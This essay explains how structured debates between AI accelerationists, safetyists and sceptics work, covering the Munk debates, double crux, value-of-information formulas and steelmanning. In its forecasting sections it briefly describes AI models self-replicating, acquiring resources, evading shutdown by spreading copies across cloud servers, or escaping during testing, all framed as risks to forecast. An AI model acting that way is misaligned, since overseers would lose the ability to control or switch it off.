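# Structured debate between accelerationists and advocates of caution on AI, and the steelman method

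## The camps in the argument over AI, and why they hold structured exchanges

The people who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence disagree about how fast it should advance. Accelerationists want companies to develop and deploy AI faster, with few restrictions set in advance. Advocates of caution want to slow, restrict or stop advanced AI until someone has shown that it is safe enough. Sceptics doubt both the great promises and the warnings of catastrophe, and stress present harms or the slow pace of real change.

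Most of the argument takes place at a distance, in manifestos, open letters and posts on X. In a structured exchange, opponents engage each other directly under rules agreed beforehand. They may debate on stage, hold a moderated conversation, write a paper together, compete in a forecasting tournament or design a study whose result both sides will accept. Organisers often recommend the steelman method, in which a speaker builds the strongest version of the opposing argument before answering it. Its opposite is the straw man, a distorted version that is easy to refute.

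Ordinary argument settles little here, because much of the dispute concerns machines that nobody has built yet. According to the Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, people can gather evidence about such futures, but the evidence "underdetermines the conclusion", so they also rely on philosophy, political intuition or group loyalty. Two well-informed people can therefore look at the same AI system and favor opposite policies.

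### The accelerationist case

The wish to speed technology up is older than modern AI. In 2004 the Extropy Institute, a Texas group devoted to improving the human condition through technology, held a summit on what its members considered excessive caution about biotechnology and other new fields. The summit led to a rule for policymakers, which More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, derived from the premise that the freedom to innovate is valuable, even critical, to humanity. Whoever proposes a restriction therefore bears the burden of proof. Regulators should count the losses a restriction causes, including the benefits people never receive, and should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. They should restrict an activity only if the possible harm is both probable and severe, and then only in proportion. A revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), added safeguards against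 bad judgement, including a devil's advocate and a date by which decision makers must review the decision.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this way of thinking to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He starts from economic growth, which he considers the source of nearly everything good. He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going. He sees AI as a general problem solver that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

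The reasoning here is respectable, although that last phrase has made it easy to dismiss. Patients die when a cure comes five years late, just as they die from a bad drug, but only the deaths from the drug are likely to cause a scandal. An accelerationist can accept that AI is dangerous and still make this argument. A one-year delay might be worthwhile if it removed a large part of the risk of extinction, but a ten-year delay that removed only a little of it would mean the deaths of a great many people whom faster medical progress could have saved. The accelerationist is therefore asking how much each year of delay would reduce the risk, and an advocate of delay should be able to answer.

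Accelerationists also argue from distrust of central control. Andreessen borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people closest to each purchase, where no planner can collect it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has a more unusual version of the argument. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, whom Lonsdale interviewed under his own name in *Ep 76*. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that regulators work from models far too simple for a chaotic society. They add that rules suppress variety, and that a society without variety adapts badly. They base this on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion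 to the variance in fitness among its members. Fisher's theorem concerns natural selection, so it supports their claim about markets only by analogy.

Beff and bayeslord also want to follow "the will of the universe", which they believe favours ever larger and more intelligent civilisations, and they profess no particular loyalty to biological life. Many people who want faster AI would disagree with them on this. An opponent who answers only these claims has not addressed the argument about regulators.

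Accelerationists add that safety rules can protect firms that are already large. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen reports that they suspect incumbents such as the AI company Anthropic of using talk of safety to win regulations that start-ups and open-source developers cannot afford to meet. Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre whose funder is a major backer of AI safety work.

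The remaining argument is about rivalry between states. Andreessen warned in 2023 that liberal democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals, and policymakers in Washington see China as that rival. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) describes the reasoning: if AI is a race against a military adversary, national security depends on running "as fast and hard as possible", and safety rules written in advance are roadblocks. The strongest version of the argument is that a country that slows down alone may not prevent the dangerous technology from being built, but only determine who gets it first.

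### The precautionary case

Andreessen lists the precautionary principle among his enemies and says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. Max More, who also opposes it, traces it to a German principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and to environmental agreements from the 1980s on. The principle has no single wording. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes much further. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, does not require measures to be cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

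Max More objects that the precautionary principle makes people assume the worst case, overlook the harm that restrictions do, and ignore natural dangers while they chase speculative ones. He argues that it would have ruled out X-rays and electric power if it had been applied in the past. These objections are strong against the Wingspread wording but much weaker against Rio's, which already takes into account how grave the harm is and what prevention costs. More himself tells regulators to give irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. The remaining disagreement between the moderate versions is over who must prove what, and how much a danger that nobody has yet observed should weigh against fairly certain benefits. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, describe the choice as either acting and fixing problems along the way or anticipating and resolving problems before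 acting.

The best-known application to AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In one sentence, it calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The fears it lists range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction.

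The main argument for caution is that an AI failure could be irreversible. Trial and error is an excellent way to make technology safe as long as people survive the errors. Aircraft became safer because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed the next design. If humanity loses control of a system more capable than itself, there may be nobody left to investigate the failure or build a safer system.

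Developers also cannot currently verify that their systems are safe. According to the Cosmos Institute, advocates of early regulation agree that a handful of companies are racing to build systems whose capabilities they cannot reliably predict, that the companies' own researchers put the probability of catastrophe well above zero, and that no company can slow down without being overtaken. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants researchers to establish first how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people. Another signatory, Stuart Russell, regards the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures from people who themselves say their product might cause human extinction. He denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense".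 Like Wingspread, the demand puts the burden of proof on the builder, but for a far graver harm.

*New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary in favour of the call, sets the standard at a risk of everyone dying that is "very low" but "not zero". Supporters are therefore asking for less than proof that nothing can go wrong, which opponents often take them to demand and which no technology could provide. The signatories respond to the worry about delayed cures by saying that AI tools for medicine and energy should go ahead, and they think those tools could deliver the benefits without superintelligence. An accelerationist will answer that the most general systems would speed up research most, so nobody can have the benefit without the danger. The two sides really do disagree about this, and evidence could bear on the question.

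Advocates of caution agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to do. In the Cosmos Institute's account, Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton want governments ready to license frontier development and order pauses. The protest group PauseAI wants an international agency and a ban on training runs above a set size. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a global treaty that enforces shutdowns, and Yudkowsky would accept air strikes on data centres that break it. Someone who debates "the precautionary position" without asking which of these policies the other speaker supports may argue against one they both reject.

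### Why two camps are too few

At a September 2025 event, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain divided the field into a "triad" of accelerationists, "safetyists" and sceptics, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *5 Contrails to Follow from BKC's 2025 Fall Launch* (2025). Safetyists fear that increasingly advanced AI could doom humanity and want significant guardrails, so they largely overlap with those who hold the precautionary position. Sceptics point to the harm AI already does in daily life, or think its capabilities are overhyped, or both.

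*The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) identifies Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as sceptics. They consider AI a "normal" technology, transformative in the way electricity was, and think its spread depends on how quickly institutions change. Sceptics of this kind want stronger consumer protection, audits for bias in hiring, and antitrust action against the largest firms. They do not fit easily into a two-sided debate, because they agree with accelerationists that talk of extinction is overblown and with safetyists that companies need rules.

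In 2023, the security writer Bruce Schneier counted three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. He separated people who worry about far-future risks from people alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes already in use. Even that division can mislead. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) examines the supposed war between researchers in AI ethics and those in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and finds that two stereotypes hide more varied views.

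Journalists still tend to divide the argument into two opposing camps. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP that the broadcaster ran on 15 September, sets "doomers" such as Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky against accelerationists such as Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Between them it places a cautious middle of large technology companies. It has no separate category for sceptics. It puts the computer scientist Yann LeCun in the go-faster camp because he dismisses warnings of existential danger, though a person can think that danger imaginary without wanting fewer rules about anything else. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), published the same day, introduces the dispute through Huang and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

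Amodei is an odd choice for the face of caution, because he warns that AI could wipe out humanity while his company builds some of the most capable systems in existence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the same combination in a junior Anthropic employee, four months into the job, whose warning on X that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views. Critics call the company hypocritical. Justen reports its defenders' reply that only a laboratory at the frontier can do the safety research that advanced systems need, press rivals to match its commitments, and raise the alarm credibly. Sam Altman of OpenAI also speaks of AI's dangers while his company accelerates. On a panel, either man could defend the cautious camp's view of the risks and the accelerationists' practice in the same answer.

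Other people combine views usually assigned to different camps. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts that AI carries real risks but distrusts rules based on predictions. He would rely on liability law, standards and disclosure as harms appear. The writer Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), describes "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to concentrate power and have focused mostly on opposing data centres. People can also share a slogan but support opposite policies. Justen notes that in Washington, both those who would deny China advanced chips and those who would sell them freely say they want to beat China.

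An invited speaker's camp is therefore a poor guide to what they will defend. Organisers are safer asking each speaker beforehand how large they think the risk is, how valuable they think speed is and what policy they want, since their answer to one question may not predict their answers to the others.

### Four aims of an exchange

Zittrain asked how anyone could take such divergent perspectives and "put them in conversation". The answer depends on the purpose of the conversation, which may be to inform an audience, change the participants' minds, identify where the two sides disagree, or find a policy both accept. A format that serves one purpose may fail at another.

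To inform an audience, the speakers need to be clear and really disagree, but neither has to change their mind. The event has worked if listeners can explain both cases fairly afterwards.

Changing the participants' minds requires nearly the opposite conditions. A speaker on camera who has an employer and a following risks something with every concession. A long private conversation reduces that risk, but the public then learns little unless someone writes it up.

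An exchange meant to locate the disagreement can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. The participants might find that they agree about how capable AI will become and disagree only about whether a government could enforce a pause. The Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a Harvard course on Zittrain's triad, has a similar aim. Its students hear guests from each camp and learn to map and compare the assumptions each view depends on. Locating disagreements this way is slow, often technical, and dull for a general audience.

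People can agree on policy without resolving their deepest disagreement. Tran gives an example from California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety plans, audits and liability on developers of large models. A working group then drafted alternatives, and its recommendations shaped a milder bill, SB 53, which acknowledged catastrophic risk, protected whistleblowers, made compliance easier and provided for public computing. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53, although major companies still fought it. None of this required agreement on how likely extinction is. The organisers of a dialogue at Harvard in November 2025 likewise had opponents build something together.

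The last two aims can conflict. Negotiators often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can interpret in its own way, but someone trying to locate a disagreement would want to examine those same words closely.

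## Turning a disagreement about AI into questions that can be argued

A stage debate needs a motion, the statement that one side defends and the other attacks. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, chose "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

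Listeners can vote against the motion for different reasons. One might think machines will never be capable enough to pose a threat, and another might expect engineers to make them safe in time. A third might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance too small to call a threat, and a fourth might agree with the motion entirely but vote no for fear of what governments would do about it. Their votes would look the same, so an organiser who wants to know where they differ has to split the motion into separate questions.

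### Four kinds of question in one motion

Most broad motions about AI mix definitions, forecasts, values and policy choices. Definitions should come first, because people who picture different events will give different odds even if they agree about the world. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined "existential catastrophe" before asking anyone how likely it was. The definition covered human extinction and any collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Someone who expects AI to leave humans alive but miserable would give a low probability under that definition and still be very worried. The forecasts of the study's two opposed groups were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms.

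Debaters can spend much of an event arguing over a vague word in the motion. An earlier Munk debate, between Mitchell and Stuart Russell, was about whether "the quest for true AI" is a great existential risk. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, they spent much of it on the meaning of "intelligence". Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. By that definition, a machine that caused a disaster by taking its orders literally would not be truly intelligent, so the motion would not cover it.

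In a forecast, people commit to what will happen, by what date and who will judge. For one question in the Rosenberg study, participants had to say whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". Even that wording leaves room for dispute. A reader could think a model passes if it rents servers from several cloud companies and keeps a copy on each, which makes it hard to switch off, or only if it can break into a guarded data centre, which is far more difficult.

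Forecasts cannot settle questions of value, such as how to weigh delayed cures against a lower risk of extinction, or whether a company may impose a small risk on people who never agreed to it. A policy choice depends on forecasts, values and how competent one expects the government to be, so people with very different forecasts can choose the same policy. One participant in the study's low-risk group thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call this group "skeptics" only because its members gave low probabilities of existential catastrophe. They need not share the views of sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

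### How the Munk debaters talked past each other

After the 2023 debate, Steven Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* (2023) listed five ways the two sides had talked past each other. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, openly and firmly supported the motion.

One confusion was whether an assessment of AI risk should count the efforts people will make to prevent a disaster. LeCun saw no existential risk because he thought engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that somebody would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outsider notices that fires seldom spread and concludes that they are not a big problem. The fire chief thinks all day about fires spreading, because the fire service and building codes are the reason they seldom do. The two could agree on every fact and still vote differently on whether fire "poses a threat".

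The speakers also ended up arguing about when dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would lead to it. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be five to twenty years away. LeCun gave a similar range for human-level AI but expected it to come from other methods, including his own. Mitchell ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The motion mentioned neither a date nor a method. Byrnes writes that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. The comparison slightly favors his side, since astronomers can calculate a meteor's path and nobody can do that for AI. A distant date is a fair reason for doubt if it makes the forecast less reliable, but a speaker who doubts the forecast for that reason should say so openly and argue for it.

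All four debaters and the moderator kept switching to policy. Byrnes thinks alcoholism is a big problem but does not want Prohibition back. Similarly, he considers existential risk from AI a very big problem, but he was weakly against a ban then under discussion on large training runs. Mitchell argued that talk of existential risk distracts from misinformation and bias. Byrnes answered that this assumes the motion is false instead of showing it, since a one-in-ten chance of extinction would deserve attention regardless of other problems. He also thought both sides combined real arguments with a mood that favoured their own camp, which he considered good tactics but a poor way to find the truth.

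Mitchell's point about distraction is a good subject for a debate, but it needs its own motion, as do the speakers' other digressions.

| What the speakers drifted into | A motion that would address it |
|---|---|
| Whether safety work will succeed | Developers will know how to control superhuman AI before they build it |
| When | AI will outperform people at nearly all cognitive work before 2045 |
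| Which technology | Language models can reach human-level intelligence without a fundamentally new design |
| What to do | Governments should license the training of the largest AI models |
| What to work on first | Research funders should put AI's present harms ahead of the risk of extinction |

Byrnes then tried to identify the beliefs behind his opponents' positions. LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes believes this design would produce a system with callous disregard for humanity. He expects that if LeCun agreed, LeCun would also drop several of his other arguments, including the claim that good people's AIs will stop bad people's AIs, because there might be no good AIs.

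Byrnes would argue four points with Mitchell. Nobody should be 99% sure that a given kind of AI is more than thirty years away. Thirty years is part of the foreseeable future. A machine could know what people consider right without caring about it. And a danger can be real before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it, just as people would take an approaching alien fleet seriously without one. The first disagreement is about how confident to be, the second about what "foreseeable" means, the third about what intelligence involves, and the fourth about what counts as evidence, so new data on AI progress would help most with the first. Byrnes is also guessing at what would change LeCun's and Mitchell's minds, which only they could confirm, and he does not say what would change his own.

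### The science court

In a 1967 article in *Science*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for separating facts from values. He had noticed that governments often take technical advice from experts who also have strong opinions about the decision. The science court, as it came to be known, would consider only the factual part of a dispute, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish its findings.

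In 1976 a federal task force chaired by Kantrowitz worked out a procedure for a science court. Each side would appoint an advocate to submit a list of factual claims, and the opposing advocate would accept or challenge each one. Scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the outcome, would hear evidence and cross-examination on the challenged claims, then state what was known and how uncertain it was. They would not recommend a policy, because that choice belonged to elected officials. The task force wanted to try the procedure on a real controversy, but the federal government never established the court.

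An AI version might examine whether current models give a novice real help in making a pathogen, or whether a limit on computing power would cover the models most likely to be dangerous. It would not consider whether to ban anything.

Critics objected that nobody can separate facts from values so cleanly. Somebody has to choose which facts the court examines, and a court that hears evidence about extinction but none about discrimination in hiring has already favoured one side's priorities. Values also affect how much evidence to require. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge the evidence strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A judge who worries more about missing a danger than about imposing a needless ban will therefore need less evidence to call a model "unsafe".

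The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide how to act on it. This is a good answer to the worry about standards of proof, and a debate organiser can apply it by asking witnesses for a probability instead of a verdict. It doesn't address which questions get asked, so both sides should help choose them.

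### Double crux, step by step

In double crux, the two people who disagree look for the question themselves. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques, developed the method for its courses, and Duncan Sabien published a description in 2017. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. It is a double crux if it is a crux for both people and they disagree about it, so that either answer would change one person's mind about the main question.

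Suppose an accelerationist and an advocate of caution disagree about licensing frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day.

1. They make the disagreement specific. "Should governments regulate AI?" becomes "Should a company need a government licence before it trains a model above a set amount of computing power?"

2. Each privately writes down what their answer depends on. The advocate of caution believes that a model could do enormous harm before its release, if thieves stole it or it escaped during testing. The accelerationist believes that tests just before release would catch any serious danger, and that licences would protect large companies from competition.

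3. They compare lists and look for a claim that matters to both. Here it is whether a model can cause a catastrophe before its developer releases it. If it can, a check at release comes too late, and the accelerationist would accept some control over training. If it cannot, the advocate of caution would settle for compulsory tests before release.

4. They imagine that they know the answer, and ask themselves whether they would really change their minds. The accelerationist pictures a convincing report that criminals stole an unreleased model and used it in a devastating attack. She realises that she would still oppose licences, because she would expect the big companies to write the rules. The protection of large companies is therefore a crux for her as well, and they have to discuss it.

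5. They repeat the process on the crux, until they reach something they can look up, test or forecast. They might ask whether a developer or government agency will confirm by the end of 2028 that thieves copied an unreleased frontier model.

The conversation may end in a difference of values, such as different views on how much power a government should have over research. Once the two know this, they can stop trying to settle the disagreement with studies. A harder problem is that many people hold a view for a dozen modest reasons, and refuting any one of them would not change their mind. They have no crux in the strict sense, though some of their reasons matter more than others.

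### Measuring how much an answer matters

Rosenberg and colleagues measure how much the answer to one question would change someone's forecast on another, even if it would not reverse their opinion. They start with an ultimate question, which in their study was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a possible crux that people can check much sooner, usually by 2030. Each participant estimates how likely the crux is to happen and how likely the catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then calculate what the participant's forecast should be if the crux did not happen.

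The "value of information" is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast. Let u be the person's present forecast, c the probability they give the crux, u₁ their forecast if the crux happens and u₀ their forecast if it does not. Then:

value of information = c × K(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × K(u₀, u)

K(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability estimates. It comes from a scoring rule in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. K(x, y) is the average improvement in that score from using x instead of y, if x is right. The institute uses base-10 logarithms. It chose a logarithmic scale because it considers a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

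The study illustrates the measure with a concerned person and a sceptic, each of whom gives a crux a 20% probability. For the concerned person, K(0.062, 0.25) is about 0.054 and K(0.297, 0.25) is about 0.0025. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.0127.

| | Forecast now | If the crux happens | If it does not | Value of information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 0.0127 | 5.2% |
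| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.0023 | 9.5% |

The last column compares the value of resolving the crux with the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question. The sceptic would learn less from that answer than the concerned person would, because she is already nearly certain. Her crux is worth less than the concerned person's in absolute terms but removes a larger share of her uncertainty.

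Value of information weights each possible update by its probability, so a frightening event that someone considers almost impossible scores low. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent if they also saw more than a one-in-ten chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%, so their failure to promise a large update does not prove that they are closed-minded.

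### When an answer can bring two people together

The value of information concerns one person at a time. For a pair, the researchers use the "value of discrimination", which is the pair's present disagreement minus the disagreement to expect once they know the answer. If a and b are the two people's forecasts, with the same small numbers as before for the two outcomes, then:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

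value of discrimination = D(a, b) − [m × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Here m is a compromise between the probabilities the two people give the crux, calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root. If the formula gives a positive value, the pair should expect to disagree less, and the study calls the question a convergent crux. If the value is negative, the study calls it a divergent crux.

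The table above gives the concerned person and the sceptic separate questions. Suppose instead that both are considering the same one, whether a contained AI disaster will happen. Such a disaster could plausibly move them in the opposite directions shown in the table, alarming the sceptic while persuading the concerned person that governments would now act. There is a 20% chance that it happens, in which case the gap between them shrinks from 24 percentage points to 2.8. There is an 80% chance that it does not, in which case the gap widens to 29.3 points. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, which is still 24 points, so although the question looks like an ideal crux, its answer is not expected to narrow the gap.

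This is no accident of the numbers. If people are consistent, their present forecast is the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by the probability of the crux:

a = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀

b = c × b₁ + (1 − c) × b₀

When both use the same c, subtracting one line from the other gives:

a − b = c × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c) × (a₀ − b₀)

The average of the two later gaps, counted with their signs, therefore equals the gap today, so the expected size of the gap cannot shrink. It stays the same if the same person would be higher in both cases, and grows if the two would swap places in one. The value of discrimination likewise can never be positive when the two people give the crux the same probability. For this pair it is about −0.11, so on the study's scale they should expect their disagreement to grow.

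The gap can shrink if they disagree about the crux itself. The invented pair below have the same opinions about the ultimate question as before, but very different expectations about the crux.

| Invented pair | Probability of the crux | Forecast now | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 60% | 25% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Sceptic | 2% | 1% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 24 | 10 | 2.1 |

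Either answer would bring these two closer together. If the event has the compromise probability of about 15%, the expected gap between them is 3.3 points, and the question removes about 95% of their disagreement on the study's scale. Their disagreement is mainly about whether the event will happen, since they broadly agree on what it would mean, so they only have to wait. Each also expects the other's estimate to change more, which gives them something to bet on.

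Two speakers can converge in this way only if they disagree about how likely the crux is, and even then they may not, since they may interpret the same outcome in incompatible ways. An organiser can check for this disagreement early by asking each speaker for a probability. If both give the same figure, learning the answer may still teach each of them a good deal, but the organiser should not advertise the debate as a way of bringing them together.

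Questions about policy need extra care because they can be read in two ways. Someone might say that the risk of catastrophe would be higher if Congress passed strict AI laws, and mean only that Congress would pass them after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered this way, treating the event as a sign of what else was going on. In a debate about licensing, people need to estimate what the law itself would do if everything else stayed the same.

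### Finding good questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an interview of about an hour for identifying experts' cruxes. The interviewer first asks for the expert's estimate of the ultimate risk, without probing the reasons, and then for the main forces behind that risk. Next, the expert brainstorms events that are at least 10% likely by a given date and would raise the estimate a lot. The expert picks the best one, adds detail and gives a new estimate assuming it happens. They repeat this for later dates. The interviewers wished they had also asked how likely each event was, because whether a question can bring two people together depends on that probability.

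Researchers interviewed 24 people and turned the results into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then judged how informative the questions were. Those that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. With only eight judges, the size of that advantage is uncertain, but some advantage is plausible because people on those websites choose questions that interest them in their own right. The method took a lot of work, and the experts tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events rather than duller, more likely ones. An interviewer who hears only about disasters could ask what the expert would expect to see two years before the disaster.

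### AI systems as crux finders

Much of that labour is reading and drafting, which language models do cheaply. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could find informative questions. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each one, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that should have an answer within a 30-day window. A separate AI system worked out when the answer became known, and the researchers measured how far the betting price moved between the day before and the day after. They calculated the value of information in bits.

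Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007, and picking the best moment in hindsight scored 0.129. An update of 0.016 bits would move a market from 50% to about 57%, and one of 0.007 bits would move it to about 55%. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than chance. The hindsight score is an unfair target because it includes surprises nobody could have foreseen, and other news may also have moved the prices. Scores closely tracked the models' general ability, so the stronger systems released since then may well do better.

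The models often picked the right topic but asked the wrong question about it. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, people bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved by 0.135 bits when police arrested two men. Bettors had already absorbed that news when prosecutors brought charges four days later, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits. Debaters make the same mistake when they wait for an official finding even though an earlier report would have changed their minds.

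Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* whether a model can predict what its own conclusions will depend on. They asked a model for the likely points of disagreement about a forecast, had it write the forecast many times, and compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which they differed. They then grouped similar questions and counted the groups that contained both predicted and actual cruxes. For 59 college basketball games, 13.4% of the groups did, compared with 39.2% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. For 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

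Falling below a random shuffle means that the predicted questions and the real ones formed largely separate clusters. In the basketball test, the model had the same scouting reports when it predicted its cruxes as when it made its forecasts, so missing information cannot explain that result. Missing information might explain part of the Metaculus result, because those forecasts drew on web searches that the predicting model never saw. The researchers mostly used small models, counted trivial and decisive cruxes equally, and did not test whether the cruxes help people make decisions.

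For someone preparing a debate, asking a model to "list the cruxes of this dispute" is the easiest approach and the least reliable. It is better to have the model write a dozen complete arguments about the motion, then compare them in pairs to find the factual claims on which they differ. The debaters can strike out the claims that would not affect their views and assign their own probabilities to the rest.

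## How to state an opponent's case at its strongest

Once two speakers have found the question that divides them, each has to answer the other's case, and can easily end up answering a case the opponent never made. Philosophers, a game theorist, an economist and a group of bloggers have proposed four remedies. These have different purposes, and a speaker can succeed at one while failing at another, though people often call all of them "steelmanning".

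### Where the four practices came from

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people do not understand opposing arguments if they hear them only from their own teachers, along with refutations. They must hear them "from persons who actually believe them". If an important truth has no living opponents, Mill would have people imagine some and supply the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. The dispute over AI has plenty of believers on both sides, so a debater who wants to follow Mill should start by talking to some of their opponents.

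The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959. He imagined a man, Charles, making five claims about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and married the British queen Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to take "Caesar" to mean whoever makes the most of these claims true. That is Julius Caesar, although he never married Boadicea, so Charles's last claim is false. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson later extended the idea to translation in general, arguing that a translator who finds that foreigners believe obvious absurdities has probably misunderstood them. Charity helps a listener work out what someone means, but it does not correct their mistakes.

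The best-known rules for critics bear the name of Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist and game theorist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett restated them in his book *Intuition Pumps* as an antidote to caricature, as The Marginalian (2014) recounts. The Non Sequitur's *Dennett on Criticism* lists all four:

1. Restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
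2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

Dennett wrote these rules from memory, according to the wiki article *Rapoport's Rules*. Rapoport's own version, in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*, is somewhat different. He took the first step from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, whose method, according to *Rogerian argument*, was to restate the other side's views to their satisfaction. Rapoport then asked debaters to identify the "region of validity" of the opponent's claim, meaning the conditions under which it is true. This is harder than listing points of agreement, because it applies to the claim in dispute. An advocate of caution might grant, for example, that the United States would lose its lead if regulation delayed American models by a year and Chinese developers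 were six months behind.

Rapoport did not always follow his own advice. In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a scholar whose paper he had criticised complained of a "wide discrepancy" between what he recommended and what he did.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in a post for Econlib (2011). In the original Turing test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones, and Caplan, a libertarian, wanted to test this. He proposed joining five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians, and Caplan bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. Caplan set no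 pass mark, but the design suggests one in six, the rate at which voters guessing at random would pick the impostor.

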